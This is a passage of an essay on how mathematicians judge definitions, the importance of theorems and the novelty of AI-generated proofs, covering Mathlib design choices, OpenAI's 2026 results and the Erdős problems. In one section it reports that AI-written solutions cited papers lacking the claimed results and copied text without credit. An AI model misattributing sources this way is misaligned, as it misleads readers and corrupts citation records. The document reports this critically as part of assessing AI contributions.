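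His main example, the Legendre symbol, looks like a bad definition. Given an odd prime p, the symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and −1 if no square does. Squares of numbers that are not multiples of 7 leave remainders 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1.

Adrien-Marie Legendre's symbol shortens the statement of quadratic reciprocity, a law that relates (p/q) to (q/p) for two different odd primes. The two are equal unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they are opposite. With the symbol, this becomes a single equation:

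(p/q) · (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4)

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 2 · 6 / 4 = 3, so the product should be −1. It is, because (3/7) = −1 and (7/3) = 1.

A skeptic could say that the equation looks simple only because the symbol hides the separate cases inside its definition. Tappenden takes this worry seriously. One could "unify" the theory of milkshakes with the theory of Saturn by inventing a word for anything that is either a milkshake or Saturn, without anyone learning anything.

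He answers that mathematicians can study the symbol and find out. The symbol respects multiplication, meaning that (mn/p) always equals (m/p) · (n/p). For instance, (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1, and (15/7) is 1 because 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. An arbitrary list of cases would be unlikely to have this property. In 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce one of Carl Friedrich Gauss's proofs of reciprocity from eight cases to two. The strongest evidence came later, from Emil Artin's far more general reciprocity law. That law centers on a function called the Artin symbol, which becomes the Legendre symbol in the quadratic case.

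The definition that looked like a patchwork was a special case of something deeper, which nobody could have known from its wording. Tappenden concludes that whether a definition is natural or artificial is itself a mathematical question, which can have a substantial answer. A critic could object that natural definitions are just those that suit human minds. Tappenden replies that the same would then apply to the categories of physics and chemistry. He admits that this will not persuade someone who accepts that consequence, but it puts mathematics on an equal footing with the sciences.

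*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) quotes a 1998 passage in which the algebraic geometer Yuri Manin wrote that mathematics owes its precision first of all to its definitions, and that everything else, even rigorous proof, is secondary. He thought the main difficulty in checking a proof is usually missing or inadequate definitions, and that readers are more troubled when they wonder "what the author wants to say" than when they are unsure whether it is correct. He added that good mathematics can exist before its proofs do, and gave as examples André Weil's conjectures and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields.

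Proof assistants remove part of Manin's difficulty, since nobody can state a theorem in Lean without defining every term. But Weatherall and Wolfson also conclude from the passage that definitions "are where mathematicians identify what they find interesting". A definition can be precise without doing this, as the functions with exponent above 1 show. Weatherall and Wolfson add that the most important work toward understanding mathematical structures very often concerns finding definitions rather than proof. Euler's formula suggests that definitions and proofs are harder to separate than this, because the step at which Cauchy's proof fails for the picture frame pointed toward the better theorem.

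### How Mathlib chooses among equivalent definitions

Library developers have to choose even between provably equivalent definitions, because everything they add later builds on the choice. For example, in the usual textbook definition of a limit, f(x) tends to L as x tends to a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it. This does not cover limits as x tends to infinity, functions that themselves tend to infinity, or cases where x approaches a only from the left. Suppose the input and the output can each behave in five ways: approach a number from both sides, from the left or from the right, or tend to ∞ or −∞. There are then 25 kinds of limit, and a theorem about applying one function after another would need 125 versions.

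Mathlib avoids this by using filters. A filter is a collection of sets, each of which, in this setting, contains everything close enough to the target. The filter for a point a consists of all sets that contain some interval around a, and the filter for ∞ consists of all sets that contain every number greater than some bound. If F is the filter for the input and G is the filter for the output, then f tends to G along F when, for every set S in G, the set of inputs that f sends into S is in F.

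This definition covers all 25 cases, and the theorem about applying one function after another has one short proof. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. Take any set S in H. The inputs that g sends into S form a set in G, so the inputs that f sends into that set form a set in F. The proof is easy for the reason Spivak gave.

A drawback of defining limits with filters is that few people meet filters in a first calculus course. To check whether a formal statement about limits means what it should, a reader must either learn about filters or rely on Mathlib's proofs that the filter definition agrees with the textbook one in the familiar cases.

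Practical considerations can outweigh mathematical ones. For general number systems, Mathlib uses "prime" in the algebraists' sense. But Mathlib's *Prime numbers*, from an older version of the documentation, defines a prime natural number as an irreducible one and then proves that this agrees with the general definition. In *nat.prime*, a discussion among Mathlib's developers, Commelin (2021) asked whether to base the definition on the general notion of a prime instead. Mario Carneiro replied that neither notion was "a clear winner". He also worried about "dependency bloat", where a basic file relies on much more of the library than it needs, and wished for a way to measure it.

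Mathlib's stated reasons for its Hölder definition are similar, and none of them concerns the constant functions. The constant c is a nonnegative real number because Lean can easily convert such numbers into the two other types that inequalities about distance require. The exponent is nonnegative so that larger distances have larger powers. According to the file, requiring a positive exponent might be better, but Mathlib did not yet have a type for positive real numbers.

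Some choices that look like bookkeeping affect the mathematics. Hölder spaces group functions by how many derivatives they have and by the Hölder exponent of the last one. In another developers' discussion, *Hölder spaces* (van Doorn, 2023), Yury Kudryashov asked whether to label these spaces with a pair of numbers or just one. A single number is neater, since 2.5 can stand for two derivatives and exponent ½. But 3 could mean either three continuous derivatives or two derivatives of which the second has exponent 1, and these are different spaces.

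Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) describes how a dedicated group of Lean users decides which definitions enter Mathlib and how to write them. Changing a definition later takes a lot of work, because proofs that used the old version may stop working. The mathematician Emily Riehl considers the process largely democratic, but says the group must settle on a single decision even though "in many cases, there's not one correct decision". The chosen definitions suit number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory or category theory. The QED Manifesto, a 1994 plan to digitize mathematics, soon ran into arguments about which definitions and frameworks to use.

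### Do theorems test definitions?

One could object that mathematicians test a definition by the theorems it makes possible. If a proof assistant can check those theorems, it can at least help to check the definition.

Some tests of a definition are objective, and Lean could check them. A few lines of algebra show that every Hölder function with exponent above 1 on an interval is constant, which leaves no theory of such functions to develop. Lhuilier showed by counting vertices, edges and faces that Euler's formula fails for some solids that meet the existing definition of a polyhedron.

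But a definition can take much longer to succeed than to fail. Tappenden counts nearly 200 years from Euler's work on reciprocity to Artin's law, which finally showed how natural the Legendre symbol is. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a more recent example. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed algebras with a strange property. An algebra, as a module over itself, is roughly a one-dimensional space, yet each of Leavitt's has the same structure as several copies of itself side by side. About four decades later, mathematicians realized that these were the simplest members of a large family of algebras, each built from a network of points and arrows, and that one can read many of an algebra's properties off its network. Anyone who in 1980 had judged Leavitt's definition by its results so far would have underrated it.

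It is also unclear what makes a definition successful. Counting theorems doesn't help, because any definition has infinitely many consequences, and the student in the rumor could have kept proving things about constant functions forever. Generality doesn't help either, because, as Tappenden points out, one can always invent broader theories that include a given function as a special case, and most of them are completely uninteresting. Theorems can show that a definition is good only if the theorems themselves matter, and a proof assistant does not check that.

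Different communities can also judge the same definitions differently. From the 1930s a secret society of mathematicians called Bourbaki promoted an abstract style that suited algebra and topology well but not graph theory, the study of networks. Quanta Magazine reports that for decades most prestigious institutions in the United States and parts of Europe sidelined graph theory, while it thrived in places such as Hungary, where Bourbaki had less influence. The definitions and theorems of graph theory were available to everyone. Standards also change over time. Weatherall and Wolfson note that mathematicians fifty or a hundred years ago would not have found the same things interesting as mathematicians do today.

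Srivastava accepts that machines can propose definitions, but he argues that choosing between them is a community's value judgment about how it wants to understand the world, not a computation with a correct output. This goes a little too far. Once number theorists wanted unique factorization, they could prove that factorization into primes is always unique, while factorization into irreducibles may not be. Their value judgment came earlier, when they decided that unique factorization was worth having.

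## What makes a conjecture or theorem important?

The numbers 8712 and 9801 are multiples of their own reversals: 8712 = 4 · 2178 and 9801 = 9 · 1089. No other four-digit numbers have this property, except palindromes such as 1221 and some numbers that end in 0, such as 1000. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that facts like this suit puzzle columns but have little appeal for mathematicians. He gave Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes as an example of mathematics of the highest class. The proof assistant Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, without distinguishing between them in importance.

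Both proofs are short. To find a prime missing from a finite list, multiply the listed primes and add 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list.

For the reversals, let the smaller number have digits a, b, c and d, and suppose that multiplying it by k reverses their order. The product has only four digits, so a is at most 4. If a is 1, then k · d must end in 1, which leaves 3 · 7, 7 · 3 and 9 · 9. Three times a number that starts with 1 cannot start with 7, and seven times such a number cannot start with 3, so k and d are both 9. The multiplication then gives c = 8 + 89b. Since c is a single digit, b is 0 and c is 8, and the number is 1089. The case a = 2 gives 2178 in the same way, and the cases a = 3 and a = 4 give no solutions. Hardy called proofs of this kind "merely a little tiresome".

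### What Hardy, Poincaré, Hilbert and Tao looked for

Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant mathematical ideas, and he thought such ideas are general and deep. A general idea is used in many mathematical constructions and in the proofs of quite different theorems. Primes are general in this sense because every whole number above 1 is a product of them, whereas the fact that 8712 is four times its reversal, 2178, depends on writing numbers in base ten.

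That fact does extend to longer numbers. For example, 9 · 10989 = 98901 and 4 · 21978 = 87912, and inserting more 9s in the middle gives further examples. In *2178 And All That* (2013), Neil Sloane studied such numbers in every base up to 100, using networks that generate them. Hardy had denied only that the fact had a "significant" generalization, so his test of significance already relies on a judgment of significance. He also thought that too much generality makes a theorem insipid.

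Depth is hard to pin down too. A theorem's statement doesn't show how deep it is, and a new proof can change what people think of its depth. Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the lower ones usually harder to reach. Euclid's proof needs no idea deeper than divisibility, so Hardy considered the theorem very important but not very deep. The prime number theorem, which says that there are about x / log x primes up to x, seemed much deeper. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin had proved it in 1896 using the theory of complex functions. In a 1921 lecture, Hardy said that a proof without that theory was extremely unlikely, and that if anyone found one, mathematicians would have to rewrite the theory of primes. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948, but mathematicians kept the old theory, and many textbooks still use complex functions.

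In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré argued that there are endlessly many facts, so researchers must choose among them and should prefer those likely to be useful again. In mathematics, he thought, the best facts reveal a kinship between things that people already knew but had thought unrelated. As Srivastava recounts, Poincaré thought that an aesthetic sense picks out the few fruitful combinations from a vast number.

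In the 1900 Paris lecture that introduced his list of unsolved problems, David Hilbert asked that a good problem be clear and easy to understand, difficult enough to be tempting but not so difficult that every effort fails, and a guide toward hidden truths. Whether a problem has the right difficulty depends on who is trying to solve it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October 2026 release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, although people had failed to solve many of the problems for decades. Hilbert also admitted that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because "the final award depends upon the gain which science obtains from the problem".

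Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty things the phrase can mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining something well, and having good taste in choosing goals, and does not settle on a single standard. His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, the result that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Mathematicians proved it in several ways, using combinatorics, dynamical systems and Fourier analysis. Ben Green and Tao then drew on these approaches to show that the primes contain such sequences too, even though the primes make up a vanishing proportion of the whole numbers. Tao suggests that good mathematics in one sense tends to lead to good mathematics in others, which would explain why the same work often meets such different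 standards.

### How Fermat's Last Theorem became important

These standards sometimes conflict. Fermat's Last Theorem easily passes Hilbert's test of clarity, but for a long time it did poorly on Hardy's test of generality. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote to a friend that the theorem hardly interested him as an isolated statement, since he could easily make up many others that nobody could prove or refute.

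By 1900 Hilbert was using Fermat's Last Theorem as his example of a very special and apparently unimportant problem that had inspired great progress. He credited it with leading Ernst Kummer to the "ideal numbers" from which the theory of ideals grew. Historians have since argued that Kummer cared more about extending quadratic reciprocity, so Hilbert may have overstated the problem's influence.

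A stronger connection appeared in the 1980s. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Gerhard Frey suggested that the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

would then be too strange to be modular. Roughly, a curve of this type is modular if a highly symmetric function, called a modular form, encodes how many solutions its equation has modulo each prime. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that Frey was right. Many number theorists already believed that every curve of this type, called an elliptic curve, is modular. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof for a large class of elliptic curves that would include Frey's. Frey's curve therefore cannot exist, and neither can a solution to Fermat's equation.

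Gauss dismissed Fermat's problem, but mathematicians later found that the same problem was connected to a conjecture that mattered for other reasons. Gauss could hardly have known this, and he was right that the theorem has few consequences of its own.

### Importance as an end and as a means

A result can be important because of what we learn from it or because of the methods people find while trying to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis is important for the first reason. Many theorems assume it, and any valid proof would remove that condition, even a proof that nobody understands. Fermat's Last Theorem was important mainly because of the methods people found while trying to prove it.

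A machine that solves a problem can take away the problem's value as a means to new ideas without changing its value as an end. Srivastava imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover all the ideas about modularity that made Wiles's proof important, with one less reason to look for them. Wiles had been fascinated by Fermat's problem since childhood, and he turned to modularity when he heard about Ribet's result. The modularity conjecture would still have been open, and somebody else might have proved it anyway, but the problem that drew Wiles to it would already have been solved.

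OpenAI's release contains a real case that looks similar. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the same question about fractions stayed open. One natural plan, which nobody could carry out, was to write down equations that have solutions in fractions exactly when a given fraction is a whole number. With such equations, any method for fractions would also work for whole numbers, so no method for fractions could exist. Leech and colleagues describe how OpenAI's model reached the conclusion that there is no method for fractions in 62 pages without finding these equations, using two other new results from the release. People who wanted the equations in order to understand how whole numbers sit among the fractions still don't have them.

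Failed attempts can also be valuable. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) describes its author's failed attempt to separate two classes of computational problems, NP and L, which led him to theorems about how a computer can trade time for memory. When an AI system solves a problem first, people make fewer attempts of this kind. The system's own failures could in principle be just as useful, but OpenAI released only ten summaries of its model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues note that all ten accompany successful proofs. Mathematicians therefore cannot learn from what the model tried on the problems it did not solve.

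However, a solved problem can still be useful. Selberg and Erdős found a new proof of the prime number theorem half a century after it was first proved, and that proof was among the achievements for which Selberg received a Fields Medal in 1950. Srivastava notes that people are still looking for an explanation of why four colors are enough for any map, although a computer-assisted proof has existed since 1976.

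A machine's proof can also show people something new about their own methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. Understanding suffers most when a proof is opaque and people lose interest once they have the answer. The number theorist Frank Calegari resists that loss of interest in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), his blog post on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He repeats what he tells his students, that the goal is understanding and that mathematics is not a race to prove something first.

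### Which problems did OpenAI try?

When OpenAI released a smaller set of results in August, it had defended its choice of problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describing all of them as of substantial interest to their own mathematical communities and several as of broad interest. By this test, a problem is important if specialists are interested in it. This description does not show how many equally interesting problems the model had failed to solve. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results, but warned that the source might be unreliable.

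The October release included more information about failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 percent of the 372 groups of results are full solutions and another 27 percent are special cases. The model therefore completely solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried.

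OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. Henry Wilton, whose field had many of its major open problems resolved that day, complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had disclosed neither its selection method nor its failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI did publish the number of attempts. The selection method matters because a 6 percent success rate on the central problems of every field would mean something very different from the same rate on conjectures that a program had collected from the closing pages of papers.

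*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how problems were chosen for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians for problems that had come up in their own research and had a proof of at most eight pages. They discarded one problem because an AI model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. They then chose ten problems to balance field, region, difficulty and novelty. Importance was not a criterion. Leaving it out is reasonable for a test of proving ability, but a high score would not show that a system can do important mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proof, and say they have no concrete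 proposal for testing such discovery.

### How mathematicians ranked the results

In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which has ½ in place of 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The new result implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

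Leech and colleagues gave the result widely different scores on several scales. They called its significance unprecedented, but quoted a view that its originality was "nothing much", because the paper presenting the result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They scored it as having no practical value. They also quoted Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected to see without a proof of the full hypothesis.

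That full proof arrived within seven weeks. The Riemann hypothesis reduces the error from roughly x^(7/8) to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the error falls from 10²¹ to 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. The October paper's result about the zeta function is now a weak consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper's methods may still be useful, and it also covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

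The only special thing about 7/8 is that the proof reaches it. The same is true of the numbers in some other results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. One result is an algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of finding some of n given numbers that add up to a target, that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps. A method from 1974 takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and 0.49 matters because researchers had long treated that as a barrier. *The Purpose of Proofs* says that too many papers contain theorems that are "really just what the best proof they can find achieves". Someone who did not know about the barrier might dismiss the Subset Sum result as one of these.

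According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. If these correspond to 90 of the 372 results, the model succeeded on at least 18 percent of the top-ranked problems it tried and on only about 8 percent of the rest. OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous problems, since it says that the proof about zeta did not come from its standard procedure. Famous problems also have a larger literature, and Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems did best on problems whose structure resembled published results. A problem's importance is evidently a poor guide to how hard it will be for an AI system.

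Some people revised their opinions after seeing the list. Xiaolei Wu, who found almost all the major open problems of his field on it, wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that others were still claiming that the solved problems in their fields were not so important. This could be wounded pride, but it could also be partly justified, because a problem that people valued for the new methods it might require is worth less once someone solves it with familiar ones. We can tell which only if people recorded their opinions before the problems were solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection that sorts problems into tiers of significance while they are still open, mostly on the advice of an editorial board of mathematicians. How much weight the tiers deserve depends on how much mathematicians agree about them.

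More generally, Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries to give their work structure and long-term goals, and writes that "the value they have is the value we have given them". This fits their use as yardsticks. It fits Fermat's Last Theorem less well, because mathematicians did not choose its connection to modularity, which Ribet had to prove.

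### Citations, prizes and dependency graphs

It would be convenient to have a proxy for importance, something measurable that stands in for it. The usual choice is the number of citations. DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted the human authors cited in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which contain 16,576 references between them. A few of the entries show how much depends on the way one counts:

| Author | Citations | Manuscripts | Groups of results |
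|---|---|---|---|
| Osamu Fujino | 120 | 37 | 12 |
| Terence Tao | 103 | 46 | 36 |
| Paul Erdős | 78 | 52 | 40 |
| Ewain Gwynne | 58 | 9 | 2 |
| Allen Hatcher | 38 | 35 | 31 |

Fujino has the most citations, but they come from only 12 of the 372 groups. Erdős appears in the most groups. Hatcher, who is best known for a textbook on algebraic topology, has fewer citations than Gwynne but appears in many more groups. Mathematicians often cite a textbook only as a source for a standard fact.

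The value of citation counts also depends on authors giving credit accurately. In the First Proof tests, AI solutions sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and labels from an earlier paper without citing it. If AI systems write a growing share of mathematics papers, such errors will make citation counts less informative. AI-written papers can also raise each other's counts. Leech and colleagues list four other papers in the October release that cite the result about zeta, but the same model wrote all four.

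Prizes are harder to inflate because they rely on expert judgment, but their rules can exclude important work. The Fields Medal goes to mathematicians under 40, so Wiles, who was 41 when he completed his proof, never received one. The Millennium Prizes go only to solutions of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that the October release solved none of these problems, but quoted Alex Kontorovich's opinion that it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

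Proof assistants make another proxy possible. A proof term contains the name of every earlier theorem it uses, so software can draw a dependency graph of a whole library, with an arrow from each theorem to the ones its proof relies on. One could then rank theorems by how many others depend on them, directly or indirectly. Unlike a citation, an arrow in this graph means that the proof uses the earlier result.

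The top of such a ranking would be uninteresting, because almost everything relies on basic facts about equality, and tactics such as `simp` insert small lemmas into proofs without the author choosing them. The ranking also depends on how people built the library. If Mathlib had defined limits without filters, facts about filters would have far fewer dependents, although the mathematics would be much the same. The culminating theorem of a theory may also have no dependents.

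An open conjecture cannot have dependents in the usual sense, because nobody can use it until it is proved, but one could count the theorems that explicitly assume it. This count would work well for the Riemann hypothesis, which many results assume, and it would measure importance as an end fairly directly. But Fermat's Last Theorem would have scored close to zero before 1994.

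## How does anyone establish that a result is new?

A result can be new because nobody has published its statement, because nobody has published an equivalent statement in other terms, because it is not a routine consequence of known results, or because its proof uses a new method. Many results are new in one of these ways and old in another, and judging each kind of novelty takes different knowledge.

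The problems of Paul Erdős include examples of all four. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, where each has a number and a status such as "open" or "solved". AI developers now test their systems on these problems. Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025, as described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

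### Four ways to be new

Problem 705 is about networks made by joining points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős asked whether three colors are always enough to give joined points different colors if every loop in the network is long enough. Aletheia answered no and cited Paul O'Donnell, who proved this around 2000. Such a paper can be hard to find, but once someone finds it, anyone who can read the two statements can see that they match.

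In Problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points one needs in d-dimensional space to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can form an equilateral triangle, which has only one distance, but four points always have at least two, so one needs four points to guarantee two distances. Other mathematicians had asked the opposite question, how many points a set can have with at most s different distances. When s = n − 1, the answer to Erdős's question is one more than the answer to theirs. After Aletheia solved the problem, human experts found the solution in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked. A search for Erdős's wording would miss that remark, and recognizing it as a solution takes someone who knows both versions of the question.

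The powerful part of a number keeps only the prime factors that occur more than once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 is 2³ · 3² = 72. In the simplest case of one part of Problem 935, Erdős asked whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can be as many times larger than n² as we like. Aletheia used the equation x² − 8y² = 1, which has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. If n = 8y², then n + 1 = x², so every prime factor of n and of n + 1 occurs at least twice, as with 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. The product of n and n + 1 is already greater than n², so it only remains to make n + 2 divisible by the squares of larger and larger primes.

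Feng and colleagues did not find this solution in print, but they judged that experts would certainly know it and that it was at the level of an exercise for graduate students. Making this judgment requires knowing the field's standard tools. Every proved theorem follows from known results, but whether it follows routinely depends on what people in the field already know how to do.

The fourth kind of novelty concerns the proof. In January 2026 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Tao wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, but that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Neel Somani obtained a proof of Problem 281 from the same model. Feng and colleagues report that this result, by contrast, was already in the literature, although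 a table in their paper still counts it as new. But Tao called the AI's proof "rather different" from earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

The clearest example of a new method is OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians soon used related techniques on other problems, which is good evidence that they learned something from the proof.

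Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

### The ten "unsolved" problems of October 2025

The site's label "open" has caused a lot of confusion. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT for literature searches when it found a published solution of an Erdős problem. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then looked for more. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which they found published solutions: 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (its second part), 903, 1043 and 1079. They also found published partial progress on ten others.

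Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. Weil later deleted the post (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*).

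At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Feng and colleagues quote an explanation that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. Finding the ten papers was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

Others soon made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI system had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that the answer followed from a theorem in a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman. Erdős had apparently posed the question after publishing the theorem.

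### From 700 problems to four new solutions

Aletheia included an AI checker, which kept 212 of its 700 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians then went through those:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

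The 50 answers to unintended readings were often trivial because a missing condition or a misunderstood term made the problem too easy. Aletheia identified the published solution for five of the eight known results. It worked out the other three, and people later found the earlier solutions.

One of those three is Problem 397. Write C(2m, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős asked whether products of such numbers, with no m repeated, coincide only finitely often. Aletheia found an infinite family of coincidences, of which the first is

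C(6, 3) · C(8, 4) · C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) · C(12, 6) · C(98, 49)

Anyone can confirm this with a computer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to the first day of the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person in an online discussion of that test had called the problem too easy.

The experts spent more time checking whether the solutions were already in the literature, and whether they addressed the intended problem, than checking whether they were correct. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but further searches and advice from outside specialists reduced the number to five. They thought none of the five was worth a research paper on its own. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting four new solutions and nine old ones.

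AI solutions to Erdős problems often turn out to be already known, which rarely happens with results that human mathematicians announce. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because many of these solutions are too simple to attract attention when people find them. They think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining ones years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but had not thought them important enough to publish. A result can therefore be unpublished but already known to people who work on the subject.

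A failed search for an earlier solution is stronger evidence that a result is new when the problem has received a lot of attention. Many specialists had written papers about the unit distance problem, and they are very unlikely to have all missed a published solution. If a problem was forgotten until Bloom listed it, a failed search is only weak evidence that nobody has solved it.

### Where the count stood in late 2026

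In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that an agent writing Lean proofs had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom reexamined the nine and found that they were formal statements from only seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. A fifth now counts as solved, though the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two remain open, because the agent had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

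Tao also started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies the wiki's entries up to June 30, 2026. The wiki listed 57 problems on which AI had worked without significant human involvement and for which nobody had identified comparable literature. For another 24, people later found comparable literature. If the two groups don't overlap, those 24 are about 30 percent of the total. This is only a rough guide to how often claims of novelty fail, because the wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The 57 could also shrink as people find more papers.

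In August, when Bloom's site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, he selected 68 conjectures for Epoch AI's benchmark. He required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He expected solutions to very probably contain important new ideas, although some might be surprisingly simple. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release. These solutions are much more likely to be new than the previous winter's results, since most of the problems had received a great deal of attention for decades. The benchmark does not measure how many of the 17 proofs contain a new idea.

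### What a formal library can find

Proof assistants can do a small part of this work. If a theorem is already in Mathlib, software can often find it. Lean's `exact?` tactic, for example, searches the library for a theorem that proves the current goal in one step. If the library has the theorem in a slightly different form, an AI system can try to derive the new statement from the old one in a few lines. A derivation checked by the kernel is better evidence than a reader's impression that the two statements amount to the same thing.

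Failing to find a result in Mathlib, however, is very weak evidence that it is new. Mathlib has roughly 266,000 theorems, many of them small lemmas and textbook facts. Epoch AI gave the systems it tested a collection of 476,000 pure mathematics papers. Even at one theorem per paper, that would be nearly twice as many results as Mathlib has, and the collection leaves out most older work because it includes only papers posted online by 2022. Adding a research theorem to Mathlib also requires formalizing every definition and earlier result it depends on, and few people would do this for a remark in a 1981 paper about distances.

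The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists Erdős Problem 707 in its timeline as resolved in October 2025 by a Lean proof written with AI. But Feng and colleagues note that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős made the conjecture, already disproves it.

Search engines for theorems in ordinary papers cover more of the literature. *From Solvers to Research* mentions two, Matlas and TheoremSearch, but notes that they still have gaps in coverage, make errors when extracting theorems, and have difficulty recognizing equivalent statements.

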